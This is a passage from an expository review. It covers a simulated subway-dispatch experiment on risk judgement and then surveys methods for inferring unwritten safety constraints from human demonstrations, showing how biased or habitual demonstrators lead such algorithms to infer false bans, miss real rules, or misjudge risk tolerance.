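Their estimates improved, but not steadily. The average error fell from 30.2% in the first episode to 21.6% in the sixth, then rose to 26.7% in the seventh and ended at 23.2%. Accidents rose as the estimates got better. By one count, the number of trapped trains rose from 22 in the fourth episode to 30 in the sixth and 44 in the seventh, then fell back to 22 in the last. (Elsewhere in the paper the peak is 46.) Lou and colleagues interpret this as a cycle of learning, overconfidence, overcorrection and recovery, in which participants began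 to take chances once they could predict the water, then became too cautious after the accidents.

Lou and colleagues compared participants with a computer model that chooses from memory. It stores past situations, choices and scores, and values each option by averaging the results of similar cases, giving more weight to those that are easier to recall. After the sixth episode, the participants' errors rose while the model's kept falling. The share of decisions on which the participants and the model agreed fell from a peak of 63% to 47% in the eighth episode, then recovered to 59%. Because the model has no emotions, they attribute the gap to psychological bias. But they used standard memory settings rather than fitting them to the participants, so people may simply give a recent accident more weight than the model does.

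The timing is also a problem for the overcorrection explanation. Participants overestimated the water by more in the seventh episode than in the sixth, but this rise can't be a reaction to the seventh episode's 44 accidents, because trapping a train ended the episode before the participant could make another estimate. It could be a delayed reaction to the 30 accidents in the sixth episode. The eighth episode provides better evidence, because most participants had just trapped a train. Only 37% of their decisions matched the choice with the higher expected score, down from 49% in the fifth episode.

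Even 49% is strange, since tossing a coin would match the best choice half the time. The benchmark may be wrong because it considers one round at a time, while an accident also spares the player the remaining rounds. With six rounds left and the tunnel certain to stay flooded, a player would lose 60 points by stopping every train but only 50 by trapping one immediately. Causing an accident would then give the highest score. Payment also depended on rank. The top half of participants received $15 and the rest $5, so someone just below the middle had a reason to gamble even when it lowered their expected score.

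The game is therefore decent evidence that people's choices swing after feedback, but weak evidence that the swings are irrational. Professional dispatchers might also behave differently, especially when passengers' lives are at stake.

### Telling the three accounts apart

The view that people weigh danger against benefit fits their avoidance of crowded exits, and perhaps the few minutes that workers in the north tower spent finding out what had happened. It doesn't easily explain why people sat in thick smoke, unless they cared a great deal about embarrassment. That behaviour better fits the view that people misjudge danger in predictable ways. So does excessive caution after an accident, if later studies confirm that it occurs. Bounded rationality explains why people obeyed a mistaken announcement or relied on the calm of others who knew no more than they did. It is also consistent with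 short-sighted choices under time pressure, and with workers ignoring an alarm because previous ones were false.

A variation on the smoke-filled room experiment would help to separate these explanations. Researchers could tell some participants that the other two people in the room have no sense of smell and are facing away from the vent, so their calm would be almost no evidence about whether there is a fire. Participants who stay because they treat others' calm as evidence should then leave nearly as quickly as people who are alone, while those who stay to avoid looking foolish should still hesitate.

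In unannounced drills, researchers could ask people how likely they think a real fire is before telling them that it's a drill. The answers would distinguish people who stay because they think the chance is 1 in 1,000 from people who stay even though they think it is 1 in 3. For the subway game, researchers could run a fairer test by paying participants for every point, letting every episode run to the end, and telling participants the true chance of a flood each round. If an accident still made them stop trains that they would have let through before, it would have changed their choices without giving them any new information about the danger.

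## How safety constraints are inferred from behaviour

People follow many safety rules that nobody has written down. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) points out that if you asked a friend to make toast in your kitchen, you would be surprised if they broke some of your plates. A household robot would have to avoid breaking them too, but its owner could easily forget to say so. With constraint inference, the robot can learn such rules from the behaviour of people who already obey them.

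A demonstrator is a person whose recorded behaviour researchers use to infer safety constraints. Most of their methods assume that the demonstrator knows the dangers and makes nearly the best choice that the rules allow. This assumption lets an observer learn from what the demonstrator doesn't do.

### Passing up a better route

If a rational person passes up a better route, some constraint must rule it out. For example, a courier might walk round a building site every morning, although the path across it is shorter. An observer who knows that the courier wants to save time can infer that the site is off limits. The inference fails if the courier enjoys the walk or has never noticed the path.

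Chou, Berenson and Ozay turned this reasoning into an algorithm in 2018. As Scobee and Sastry describe it, the algorithm samples routes that would have earned the demonstrator more than the one they took. The places on those routes that the demonstrator never visited become possible constraints. There may be hundreds of them, and the algorithm has no principled way to rank them.

Scobee and Sastry introduced the ranking that many later methods build on. Their method starts with a model of everything a person might do and a known reward, such as minus the distance travelled. Constraints are whatever must be removed from the model to explain how people behave. For example, a general model of a car might allow speeds of up to 500 km/h and acceleration of up to 12 m/s². On a particular road, the speed limit might rule out anything above 100 km/h, and a weak engine might rule out acceleration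 above 4 m/s². The method treats both limits alike, so it can't distinguish what a driver refuses to do from what the driver is unable to do.

To score a possible set of constraints C, they apply noisy rationality to the whole routes that C allows. Each of these has probability

$$P(\text{route}) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\text{route})}}{Z(C)}$$

where R is the reward and Z(C) is the sum of e^{βR} over all the routes that C allows. Forbidding a route doesn't change the reward of any other, but it makes Z smaller and so makes the remaining routes more likely.

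Suppose that a direct route costs 4, a detour costs 6, and β is 1. If nothing is forbidden, the chance that one person takes the detour is

$$P(\text{detour}) = \frac{e^{-6}}{e^{-4} + e^{-6}} \approx 0.119$$

If the direct route is allowed, the chance that all five people take the detour is 0.119⁵, or about 0.000024. If the direct route is forbidden, the detour is the only route and the chance is 1. The observations are therefore about 41,500 times as likely with the constraint as without it.

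The strength of this evidence depends heavily on how reliably people choose the better option:

| β | Chance that one person detours if nothing is forbidden | Chance that all five do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 1 in 54 |
| 0.5 | 27% | 1 in 711 |
| 1 | 12% | 1 in 41,500 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 1 in 531 million |

Scobee and Sastry treat all the constraints they consider as equally likely beforehand. An observer who initially put the chance that the direct route was off limits at 1 in 1,000 would raise that estimate to about 98% after seeing the five detours if β is 1, but only to 5% if β is 0.1. The behaviour is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the assumption about how well people choose.

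The method also can't handle exceptions. If a sixth person takes the direct route, that observation has a probability of zero under the constraint, so the algorithm has to reject the constraint, even if five hundred more people take the detour. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that the algorithm can learn a constraint only if every demonstration obeys it.

### Choosing what to forbid

On a real map, the explanation that fits best is always that everything nobody did is forbidden. To avoid this answer, the algorithm adds constraints one at a time:

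1. Work out how likely each route would be for someone under no extra constraints.
2. List the candidates. Each is a single place, a single action, or a single feature, such as wet floor.
3. Discard any candidate that would rule out a route somebody took.
4. Forbid the candidate that eliminates the most probability, then recalculate the remaining routes.
5. Repeat until the next constraint would hardly improve the match between predicted and observed behaviour.

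The fourth step follows from the formula, because eliminating the most likely unused routes shrinks Z the most. In the fifth step, the algorithm measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. When everybody takes the same route, the divergence is the negative natural logarithm of that route's predicted probability.

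Adding a third route to the example, a long way round that costs 9, shows how the algorithm stops:

| What is forbidden | Direct route | Detour | Long way | Mismatch if everyone detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.6% | 11.8% | 0.6% | 2.13 |
| Direct route | 0 | 95.3% | 4.7% | 0.05 |
| Direct route and long way | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Forbidding the direct route reduces the mismatch by 2.08, and forbidding the long way as well would reduce it by only another 0.05. Scobee and Sastry mostly used a threshold of 0.1, so the algorithm would stop after one constraint. With a threshold of 0.01, it would also forbid the long way, even though the route's slowness is enough to explain why people avoid it.

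Adding constraints one at a time also saves computation, since 20 candidates can form more than a million combinations. The resulting set may not be the best of its size, but it always eliminates at least 63% as much probability as the best set would.

In a simulated test on a grid of 81 squares, the algorithm analysed 100 trips from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. Constraint inference can only discover rules against things people would otherwise do, and nobody making that trip would want to move that way, so the absence of such moves was no evidence of a rule.

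### Sixteen people and an obstacle

Scobee and Sastry also tried the method on 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle on the floor. They divided the floor into one-foot squares and recorded which squares people crossed between a fixed start and goal.

The algorithm requires a reward as input, so the researchers first estimated a distance-based reward from walks across the same space without the obstacle. These walks also showed how closely people keep to the shortest path when nothing is in the way, so the researchers didn't have to guess a value for β.

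The algorithm correctly inferred from the later walks that there was an obstacle in the middle. It missed some of the squares the obstacle covered, but the squares it marked made people unlikely to enter those. It also marked three free squares. A lower threshold would have found more of the obstacle, but could also have produced more spurious constraints.

The spurious squares matter because the algorithm treats a square as prohibited whenever it predicted that people would use it and they didn't. People might have avoided those squares to leave themselves room, out of habit, or by chance, since there were only 16 people. A robot that learned from these walks would treat the squares as prohibited whatever the reason.

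The test was also an easy test of the rational actor assumption. The volunteers could see the obstacle and knew exactly what would happen if they walked into it. They didn't have to judge small probabilities, where the evidence that people systematically depart from rationality is strongest.

### How much danger a demonstrator tolerates

The formula for routes holds exactly only if each action has only one possible result. On an icy path, a walker chooses where to step but not whether to slip, and the formula would treat a lucky slip as something the walker had chosen. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) corrects this by modelling people as choosing each action before they know its result.

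They also replaced absolute prohibitions with chance constraints, which allow a small probability of entering a dangerous state x:

$$P(\text{next state is } x \mid \text{action}) \le \psi(x)$$

If ψ(x) is 0, the demonstrator won't accept any risk of entering x. If it is 1, there is no constraint.

The algorithm infers the lowest limit that no demonstration has broken. Imagine a hiker on a ridge whose recorded steps carried a 1%, 3% or 5% chance of going over the edge, while a quicker line with a 10% chance went unused. The inferred limit would be 5%. A lower one would contradict the hiker's behaviour, and a higher one would explain less of it. (The algorithm also sets a minimum, so that it never rules out every possible step from a place beside the drop.)

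A single step therefore determines the inferred tolerance. If the hiker took the 5% step by mistake, the algorithm will still record a tolerance of 5%. It also uses the actual probabilities, even if the hiker believed they were different. The limit applies to each step, not to the whole walk. Someone who took 20 steps, each with a 5% risk, would have a 64% chance of falling, which few hikers would knowingly accept. As with seat belts, a tolerance inferred from one occasion may be a poor guide to the total risk a person would accept.

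McPherson and colleagues tested the algorithm on 100 simulated trips across a grid in which every move had a 10% chance of going in the wrong direction. The simulated travellers followed noisy rationality exactly, though the researchers suggest that prospect theory might describe human experts better. The first five constraints the algorithm chose were correct, but the sixth was not. The researchers had fixed the limit at 25% for every real and possible constraint, so the test shows that the algorithm can find where the dangers are but does not show whether it can measure how much risk somebody tolerates.

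### The safe set in a supervisor's head

A person's constraints can also be inferred from when they intervene in another agent's behaviour. In *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018) studied people who supervise robots and step in when one seems about to crash. They proposed that a supervisor has a mental "safe set" of situations from which they believe the robot can still avoid every obstacle, and intervenes when the robot leaves that set.

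The supervisor's safe set depends on how agile they think the robot is. The simulated robots in the study moved at 3 units a second and could turn at up to 1 radian a second, so their tightest turning circle had a radius of 3 units. A robot heading straight for the centre of a round obstacle with a radius of 1 can still swerve clear if it is at least 2.65 units from the centre. A supervisor who thinks it can turn at only 0.75 radians a second will want it to start turning at least 3 units away, and will step in between those two distances even though the robot could still avoid the obstacle without help.

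McPherson and colleagues calculated a safe set for each of a range of turning speeds. For each supervisor, they then chose the set whose edge best matched where that supervisor intervened, allowing for random error. This method makes a weaker rational actor assumption than most constraint inference, because supervisors can be wrong about the danger as long as they act sensibly on what they believe.

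The researchers also assumed that supervisors never overestimate a robot's agility, and they excluded participants whose learned sets violated this assumption. The study therefore leaves out overconfident supervisors, who cause crashes by stepping in too late.

Twelve participants each drove a robot for a minute to become familiar with it, then watched robots approach an obstacle and chose when to intervene. Finally, they supervised teams of robots that had a 20% chance of failing to notice an obstacle. They lost points for removing an obstacle, but half as many as for a crash. The robots avoided obstacles using a safe set based on their true abilities, one learned from the participant supervising them, or one that treated every obstacle as twice its real size.

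| Safe set the robots used | Needless interventions per trial | Predicted, relative to true abilities | Observed, relative to true abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| True abilities | 12.54 | 100% | 100% |
| Learned from the supervisor | 7.31 | 55% | 58% |
| Double-sized obstacles | 4.68 | 29% | 37% |

The predictions based on the earlier interventions were fairly accurate. But keeping robots well away from obstacles reduced needless interventions at least as much as learning each person's safe set did, and the difference was not statistically significant. Participants didn't clearly prefer the learned version, nor did they trust it significantly more than the one based on true abilities. So the experiment supports the idea that supervisors act on mental safe sets, but it doesn't support the claim that robots need to learn each person's set.

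### Why many constraints fit the same behaviour

Even with a perfectly rational demonstrator, several constraints can explain the same behaviour. The survey by Liu and colleagues illustrates this with a path that bends away from the straight line to its destination. A barrier across the middle explains the bend. Barriers further up or down also fit the path, because the traveller never goes there, but they hardly affect the route.

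One solution is to prefer minimal constraints, the smallest set that accounts for what people did. In the survey's example, that set is the barrier in the middle. Continuous maps have no separate squares to count, so researchers train a neural network to estimate how likely each action is to be allowed, and penalise the network for forbidding too much.

Preferring small constraints stops the algorithm from forbidding everything, but it isn't evidence that the real rule is small. Suppose a factory forbids visitors from the whole workshop floor, and the only reason anyone would enter is to cut across one corner. From the visitors' behaviour, the algorithm would infer that only the corner is forbidden. A robot following that constraint would break the real rule if it later had a reason to cross the middle of the floor.

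Watching people do different tasks in the same place is a better solution. If some visitors want to reach the far door and others the tool store, their detours will reveal more of the forbidden area, and the places they cross will show what is allowed. Kim and colleagues combined demonstrations of several tasks, assuming that every demonstrator obeys the same constraints and that the algorithm knows each task's reward. The algorithm alternates between finding the best way to do each task under the current constraints and changing the constraints to forbid whatever its solutions do that the demonstrators don't.

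The algorithm was tested on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls, but the demonstrators treated them as forbidden. From a single task, the algorithm learned spurious walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning a separate set of walls for each task and then merging them didn't work either. When the algorithm learned from all ten tasks together, it recovered roughly the right maze.

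Ten tasks were enough for an approximate answer, but Kim and colleagues prove that identifying a constraint exactly can take as many distinct demonstrators as there are combinations of state and action. For Scobee and Sastry's small grid, with 81 squares and eight directions of movement, that would be 648 demonstrators. Each demonstrator must also do the best they can within the rules and have something to gain by breaking them.

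Kim and colleagues think recovering the exact constraint is usually the wrong goal. They prove that their algorithm can instead learn to behave about as safely as the demonstrator while earning at least as much reward, provided that the real constraint is among those it considers. The guarantee holds even if the demonstrator's choices aren't optimal. When they added random errors to a simulated demonstrator's movements, the algorithm no longer found the exact constraint, but it still learned to act as safely as the demonstrator and earn more. However, a robot that learns from a careless demonstrator can meet this standard without being any safer than the demonstrator.

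### The point of no return

Suppose a driver never hits a wall. The car needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second if its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second, so the driver will never be 30 metres from the wall at that speed. An observer who sees only safe trips can't tell whether the driver is avoiding the wall or every situation in which hitting it has become unavoidable.

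*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that constraint inference learns the backward reachable tube, a larger set that contains the failure states and every state from which failure is inevitable. The proof first shows that a driver who avoids the wall must also avoid the tube, so the best behaviour is the same whether the wall or the tube is forbidden. It then shows that a learner that knows of no constraint would enter every part of the map at some point, while a safe expert would enter every part except the tube. Comparing their behaviour therefore identifies exactly the tube.

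The second part assumes that the expert's near-optimal behaviour is noisily rational and has some chance of reaching every state that is still safe. Real drivers don't explore like this, although combining many tasks makes the assumption more plausible. Drivers also leave themselves extra room. If they keep the safety margins that Summala and Näätänen described, an algorithm that learned from them would forbid the margin as well as the tube.

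Qadri and colleagues checked the result with two simulated cars, one more agile than the other, that had to drive round a circular obstacle. They used about 200 combinations of start and destination. The learned constraints resembled the tubes the researchers had calculated directly, and the constraint for the less agile car was visibly larger. The errors were mainly in areas the demonstrators had rarely visited.

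A learned constraint can therefore be wrong for a different vehicle. With brakes twice as strong, the car in the example would need only 20 metres to stop, so the constraint learned from the original car would make it slow down much too early. Transferring a constraint from a more agile car to a clumsier one is safer. The behaviour of a car that can avoid an obstacle at the last moment shows little more than where the obstacle is, and the clumsier car can work out its own stopping distance from that. The same presumably applies to people. An elderly pedestrian's walking speed partly determines which gaps in traffic they refuse.

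### Constraints and corrected rewards

A simpler method is to leave constraints out and adjust the reward until the demonstrator's behaviour looks optimal. If people avoid the direct route, the algorithm can give it a penalty instead of forbidding it. Hugessen and colleagues found in 2024 that, on the same task, this worked about as well as learning constraints.

*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods mathematically and in simulations. Reward correction needs less data. The upper limit on the number of observations required is higher for constraint inference by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight given to a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. If γ is 0.9, the factor is 100. The real difference could be smaller, since these are upper limits, but reward correction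 also learned faster in the simulations.

However, penalties may stop working when the rewards change, as in the earlier example of a traveller choosing between two paths. In four simulated grids, Yue and colleagues learned penalties and constraints from demonstrators who received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. They then raised the reward to between 2 and 15 and the chance of a random move from 5% to 10%. Agents that used the learned penalties took unsafe shortcuts because the larger reward outweighed the penalty, while those that used the learned constraints stayed safe.

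The guarantee behind this result covers only absolute prohibitions, and only actions that would have been tempting in both the old environment and the new one. Under a soft constraint, which limits the average cost, an action can become acceptable again if circumstances change. Yue and colleagues still expect constraints to hold up better than penalties.

Their analysis also relies on the strictest form of the rational actor assumption. If an action would have earned more than the demonstrator's, it must be forbidden, because otherwise the demonstrator wouldn't have been optimal. The analysis makes no allowance for someone who overlooked a better action, and the researchers leave demonstrators who choose less well to future work.

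### Methods from 2026

Two recent methods try to learn safe behaviour without being too cautious about everything the demonstrators didn't do.

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, use demonstrations to teach an agent to act safely without trying to recover the constraints. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, estimates how likely it is that a situation belongs among those in the demonstrations. In familiar situations, the agent earns the normal reward for its task. In unfamiliar ones, it receives a safety penalty instead, and the algorithm tries to keep the value of each action below that of the most similar demonstrated one, so that an unexplored shortcut doesn't look better than a known safe route merely because it is quicker. An agent that strays into unfamiliar territory also has a reason to return,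 whereas some earlier methods rejected the whole trip after one doubtful step.

SafeQIL relies less on the demonstrators' choices being the best available, because it doesn't infer that a better route they didn't take must be forbidden. But it still treats what they did as safe and worth imitating, and it doesn't produce a list of rules that an engineer could inspect or use in a different robot.

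Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, return to the original inference and apply it to small changes in behaviour. Their algorithm looks for two kinds of evidence:

- **A limit that holds the demonstrator back.** If a driver would gain by going faster but stays at exactly 100 km/h, there is probably a limit at 100. The mathematical version of this idea, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, says that at the best allowed choice, the pull of the reward and the push of the constraint must balance.
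- **A better alternative nearby.** The algorithm takes a short stretch of a demonstration, alters the actions slightly and predicts where they would have led. If the altered version would have earned more, including what the demonstrator could expect to earn afterwards, the algorithm treats it as forbidden.

The second kind of evidence replaces real examples of unsafe behaviour, which are dangerous to collect. Zhang and colleagues prove that a more rewarding alternative must break a constraint somewhere, but only if the demonstrator's behaviour was the best possible and the predictions are accurate. If a cyclist takes a corner wide because they are tired, for example, the algorithm would wrongly forbid the tighter line. The researchers don't expect these conditions to hold exactly and treat the result as a useful approximation.

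The approximation worked well in simulations. In four mazes, the overlap between the learned and real forbidden areas averaged 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. ICSDICE, the leading earlier method for learning from a fixed set of recordings, scored 0.43, although it also learned from recordings of behaviour that might have broken the rules. In five tasks with simulated robots, agents trained with the new method broke the real constraints 35% to 97% less often than those trained with ICSDICE.

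Zhang and colleagues also tested an easier problem, in which the algorithm knew the form of the constraint and had to find only one number from a single demonstration. For two simulated robots, the real boundary was at −3. The algorithm put it at −2.98 for one and at −2.05 for the other, whose demonstrations had fitted the conditions for optimal behaviour less closely.

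## What departures from rationality do to inferred constraints

Analysts who infer constraints from what people avoid assume that those people choose rationally. If they don't, the analyst's model is misspecified, meaning that it doesn't match how people actually choose. The analyst may then infer a constraint that doesn't exist, miss one that does, or misjudge how much risk people accept.

### A ban that doesn't exist

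In the earlier example of two routes, the direct route costs 4, the detour costs 6, and β is 1. Now suppose the direct route also carries a 1% chance of an accident that costs 100. Its expected cost rises to 5, which is still less than the detour. If nothing is forbidden, a noisily rational walker takes the detour with probability

$$P(\text{detour}) = \frac{e^{-6}}{e^{-5} + e^{-6}} \approx 0.27$$

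Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function turns a 1% risk of a loss into about 4%. A walker who weighs the risk of an accident that way treats the direct route as a loss of 8 and takes the detour 88% of the time.

| Walker | Cost of the direct route, as the walker weighs it | Chance of a detour | Chance of five detours out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs the 1% risk correctly | 5 | 27% | 0.14% |
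| Treats 1% as 4% | 8 | 88% | 53% |
| Doesn't know about the danger | 4 | 12% | 0.002% |
| Obeys a ban on the direct route | – | 100% | 100% |

Suppose five walkers who overweight the risk all take the detour. An analyst who assumes they are rational will calculate that this is 711 times more likely if the direct route is forbidden than if it is allowed. An analyst who initially put the chance of a ban at 1 in 100 would then raise it to 88%. With the right model of the walkers, the analyst would raise it only to about 2%.

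The algorithm that Scobee and Sastry proposed would infer the ban even more readily, because it has no prior against bans. Under the rational model, banning the direct route reduces the mismatch between predicted and observed behaviour by 1.31, far more than the usual threshold of 0.1. Under the correct model of the walkers, the reduction is only 0.13, but this still exceeds the threshold, so the algorithm would still infer the false ban.

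More walkers would help, because each one who overweights the risk still has a 12% chance of taking the direct route, and a single direct trip rules out the ban. The chance that 20 of them all take the detour is only 8%. But this depends on people making random errors. The more reliably they act on a misjudgement, the more convincing the false ban becomes. If β is 2, these walkers detour 98% of the time, and the chance that all 20 do so is 70%. The rational model with the same β would give even five detours a probability of only 1 in 41,500.

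A false ban of this kind is also harder to dismiss than one caused by too little data. In a simulation in *Towards Mutual Understanding between Mortals and Machines in Motion for Safety* (McPherson, 2022), the algorithm first found a real constraint, on a square that an unconstrained traveller would have avoided only 29% of the time. It later added a false constraint on a square that such a traveller would have avoided 96% of the time anyway, so an analyst could have dismissed it as weakly supported. The equivalent figure for the walkers' false ban is 27%, so it looks as well supported as the real constraint.

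There is some evidence that people avoid more than they need to. McPherson analysed the earlier experiment with supervisors of simulated robots. They made 397 interventions when the robot could still have steered clear, and in 115 of these it could have cleared even an obstacle twice the size. The safe sets inferred for three supervisors resembled the one calculated from the robot's true abilities, and those for another three resembled the one calculated for double-sized obstacles. The other five had a different shape, which McPherson attributes to a preference for turning early and gradually. An algorithm that assumed the supervisors knew exactly what the robot could do would classify a lot of safe ground as dangerous, whether the supervisors had misjudged the robot or disliked sharp turns.

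### A real rule that disappears

Now suppose that a site does forbid the direct route because of the accidents. Most walkers know the rule and obey it, but one newcomer has not heard of it and has used the route 20 times without an accident. To this walker the direct route costs 4, so they take it 88% of the time. A single recording of such a trip makes the algorithm reject the ban.

Collecting more data makes this worse. If 2% of recorded walks are by people who don't know about the danger, the chance that at least one of these people takes the direct route is 16% in 10 walks and 83% in 100. With more recordings, we are less likely to infer a false ban but more likely to miss a real one.

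Scobee and Sastry assume that whoever supplies the demonstrations has already discarded those that break the rule. But someone who doesn't know the rule can only judge a trip by its outcome, and 99 of every 100 trips along the direct route end safely. Removing the trips that ended in an accident would therefore leave almost all of the violations in the data.

Allowing for imperfect demonstrators in general does not help much either. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) accepts demonstrations that earn less than the maximum reward, but still assumes that none of them violates the true constraint. Its method could handle someone who walks slowly along a permitted route, but not someone who strays onto a forbidden one.

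People can also know about a danger in general and fail to notice it at the time. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulated drivers who plan using only the objects they attend to. Drivers lost 100 points for hitting a parked car, and a car on ice had a 40% chance of slipping sideways. The best plan avoided both ice patches on the road. A driver with a moderate tendency to ignore ice drove over the first patch but avoided the second, while a driver with a strong tendency drove over both and risked hitting the parked cars.

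Constraints would be especially hard to infer from the moderately inattentive driver. Because the driver crossed the first patch of ice, an algorithm with "ice" as a candidate constraint would have to reject it, even though the driver went out of their way to avoid the second patch. The algorithm might instead forbid only the second patch's location. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that people learn what to ignore from where they usually drive, so someone from southern California may pay less attention to ice than someone from North Dakota. If so, a robot that learned from recordings of Californians could treat ice as harmless in North Dakota.

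The same ambiguity arises when inferring rewards. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) points out that demonstrations alone can't show whether a person deliberately gave a feature low priority or wasn't attending to it.

### A tolerance for risk that nobody has

McPherson and colleagues' method infers how much risk a person accepts from the true probabilities, regardless of what the person believed. Suppose a hiker would never knowingly take a step with more than a 2% chance of a fall, but crosses a ledge where the chance is 10% because they believe it is 1%. The method will infer that the hiker accepts a 10% risk.

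A robot that adopted this limit would take risks the hiker would find appalling. Over 20 steps with a 10% risk each, the chance of at least one fall is 88%. The hiker, who thinks each of those steps carries a 1% risk, would estimate the chance at 18%. If all 20 steps were at the hiker's real limit, the chance would be 33%.

The opposite mistake makes the robot too cautious. A hiker with the same 2% limit who treats a 1% risk as 4% will refuse steps they would accept if they weighed the risk correctly. If this hiker is the only demonstrator, the inferred limit will be below 1%.

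These errors don't cancel out in a group, because the riskiest recorded step sets the limit for everyone. If nine hikers judge the ledge correctly and refuse to cross it, and the tenth thinks it is nearly safe and crosses, the inferred limit is still 10%. Recording more hikers will tend to push the limit up towards the risk that the most mistaken of them accepted.

### Short foresight and habit

Suppose there is no accident risk, so the direct route costs 4 and the detour 6. The direct route starts with a steep climb, so its first half costs 3 and its second half 1. The detour starts on the flat, so its first half costs 1 and its second half 5. A walker who considers only the first half compares 3 with 1 and takes the detour 88% of the time. An analyst who assumes unlimited foresight expects detours 12% of the time, so would treat five in a row as very strong evidence of a ban. If the direct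 route is instead easy at first and has a cliff edge near the end, a walker with short foresight sets off along it, and the analyst misses a real constraint.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) give a similar example with rewards in *Human irrationality*. A simulated walker on a small grid looks at most four steps ahead, so it heads for a reward at the bottom and ignores a larger one at the top that is farther away than that. A noisily rational walker would probably go that way only if the bottom reward were nearly as large, so an analyst who assumes noisy rationality will overestimate the bottom reward. If the analyst knew both rewards and was looking for constraints, the same path would suggest that something blocked the way to the top.

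Habit is harder to fit into these models because it concerns which options a person considers at all. The closest formal idea is choice-set misspecification. *introduction to choice set misspecification in reward*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes it as a difference between the choices a person could have considered and those a robot assumes they considered. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a 2020 finding by Freedman, Shah and Dragan that this can be catastrophic in some cases.

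Suppose a walker started taking the detour when the direct route was closed for repairs. The route reopened years ago, but the walker never thinks of using it. They always take the detour, as they would under a ban, so recordings of the same journey can't show whether the cause is habit or a ban, however many there are. Habit can also hide a real constraint, if someone keeps using a route after the site has closed it.

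Habit also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because Scobee and Sastry treat demonstrations as independent. In the example with the 1% accident risk, five detours by five rational walkers favour a ban by 711 to 1. But if one person chose the detour once and then repeated it out of habit, the five trips reflect only one choice, which favours a ban by less than 4 to 1.

### What simulated people show about inferred rewards

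Researchers have measured the effects of misspecification mainly on inferred rewards, and mostly with simulated people, so any conclusions about constraints have to be inferred from those results. Using simulated people is reasonable because, as Chan and colleagues point out, nobody knows a real person's true rewards, so there would be nothing to check the inferred rewards against.

Chan and colleagues simulated people with one bias at a time, including short foresight, optimism, loss aversion and an exaggerated sense of control over chance events. Their simplest environments had 64 possible sets of rewards, and they measured how much probability an analyst gave to the true set after watching the simulated person. An analyst who assumed noisy rationality did much worse than one who knew the bias, and could do worse than one who ignored the behaviour and kept their initial beliefs. Assuming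 the wrong model of the person also made the inferences much worse in a simulation of motorway driving.

When walkers overweight danger, observing them can make an analyst's beliefs less accurate. There was no ban, but seeing five detours raised the analyst's belief in one from 1% to 88%.

The model of the person doesn't have to be perfect, though. Chan and colleagues found that an analyst who knew the type of bias but not its strength often did much better than one who assumed noisy rationality. With short-sighted people, even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness was an improvement. For example, an analyst could assume that the person gave steadily less weight to later rewards when the person actually ignored rewards more than a few steps away. Real people have several biases at once, so this may be harder outside a simulation.

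Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, tested a bias much closer to the one in the two-route example. Simulated users compared pairs of actions by a robot moving among pedestrians, such as slowing down or turning left. The researchers simulated each action 50 times and recorded how close the robot came to people and how far it made them deviate, along with its progress, smoothness and number of collisions. Some users chose according to expected utility and others according to cumulative prospect theory. The researchers trained two learners, one assuming each theory.

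The learners were scored by regret, the value lost when the robot chooses by the learned model instead of the user's own. Each learner did best with the users it was designed for. With prospect-theory users, the prospect-theory learner's regret fell steadily as it saw more comparisons, while the expected-utility learner's stayed higher. When users followed expected utility, the prospect-theory learner's extra flexibility was a disadvantage, and the expected-utility learner had lower regret.

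Tung and colleagues suggest that the expected-utility learner explains risk-sensitive choices by distorting the rewards. In the two-route example, an analyst who knows there is no ban could explain why walkers detour 88% of the time by assuming that an accident means a loss of 400 instead of 100. With that figure, the analyst would predict the walkers' choices perfectly at a 1% risk. But at a 50% risk, the analyst would calculate an expected loss of 200, whereas the walkers, who underweight a 50% risk, would treat it as a loss of about 45.

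The experiment is preliminary. It provides little evidence about very rare collisions, because 50 simulations would miss a collision with a 1% probability 60% of the time. Tung and colleagues also put Tversky and Kahneman's parameter values into a different weighting formula, which turns a 1% risk into nearly 6% if it uses the value for losses. The simulated users followed one of the two theories exactly, so the results show what would happen if people followed prospect theory but are not evidence that they do. The researchers leave tests with real people to future work.

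Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) studied real participants in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*. A model that allowed for each person's attitude to risk captured their driving better than one that assumed they cared only about the average outcome, especially when collisions were possible. This suggests that the average-outcome assumption fits worst in dangerous situations, where constraints matter. However, a better fit to behaviour doesn't show that the inferred values were closer to what the drivers wanted.

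### How wrong a model can be

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the conclusion. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a small error in the model can lead to a large error in the inferred rewards. For any set of recorded actions, they can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose true rewards are very different from the inferred ones. The example is contrived, because this person departs from the model in precisely the recorded actions.

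They also prove a more encouraging result:

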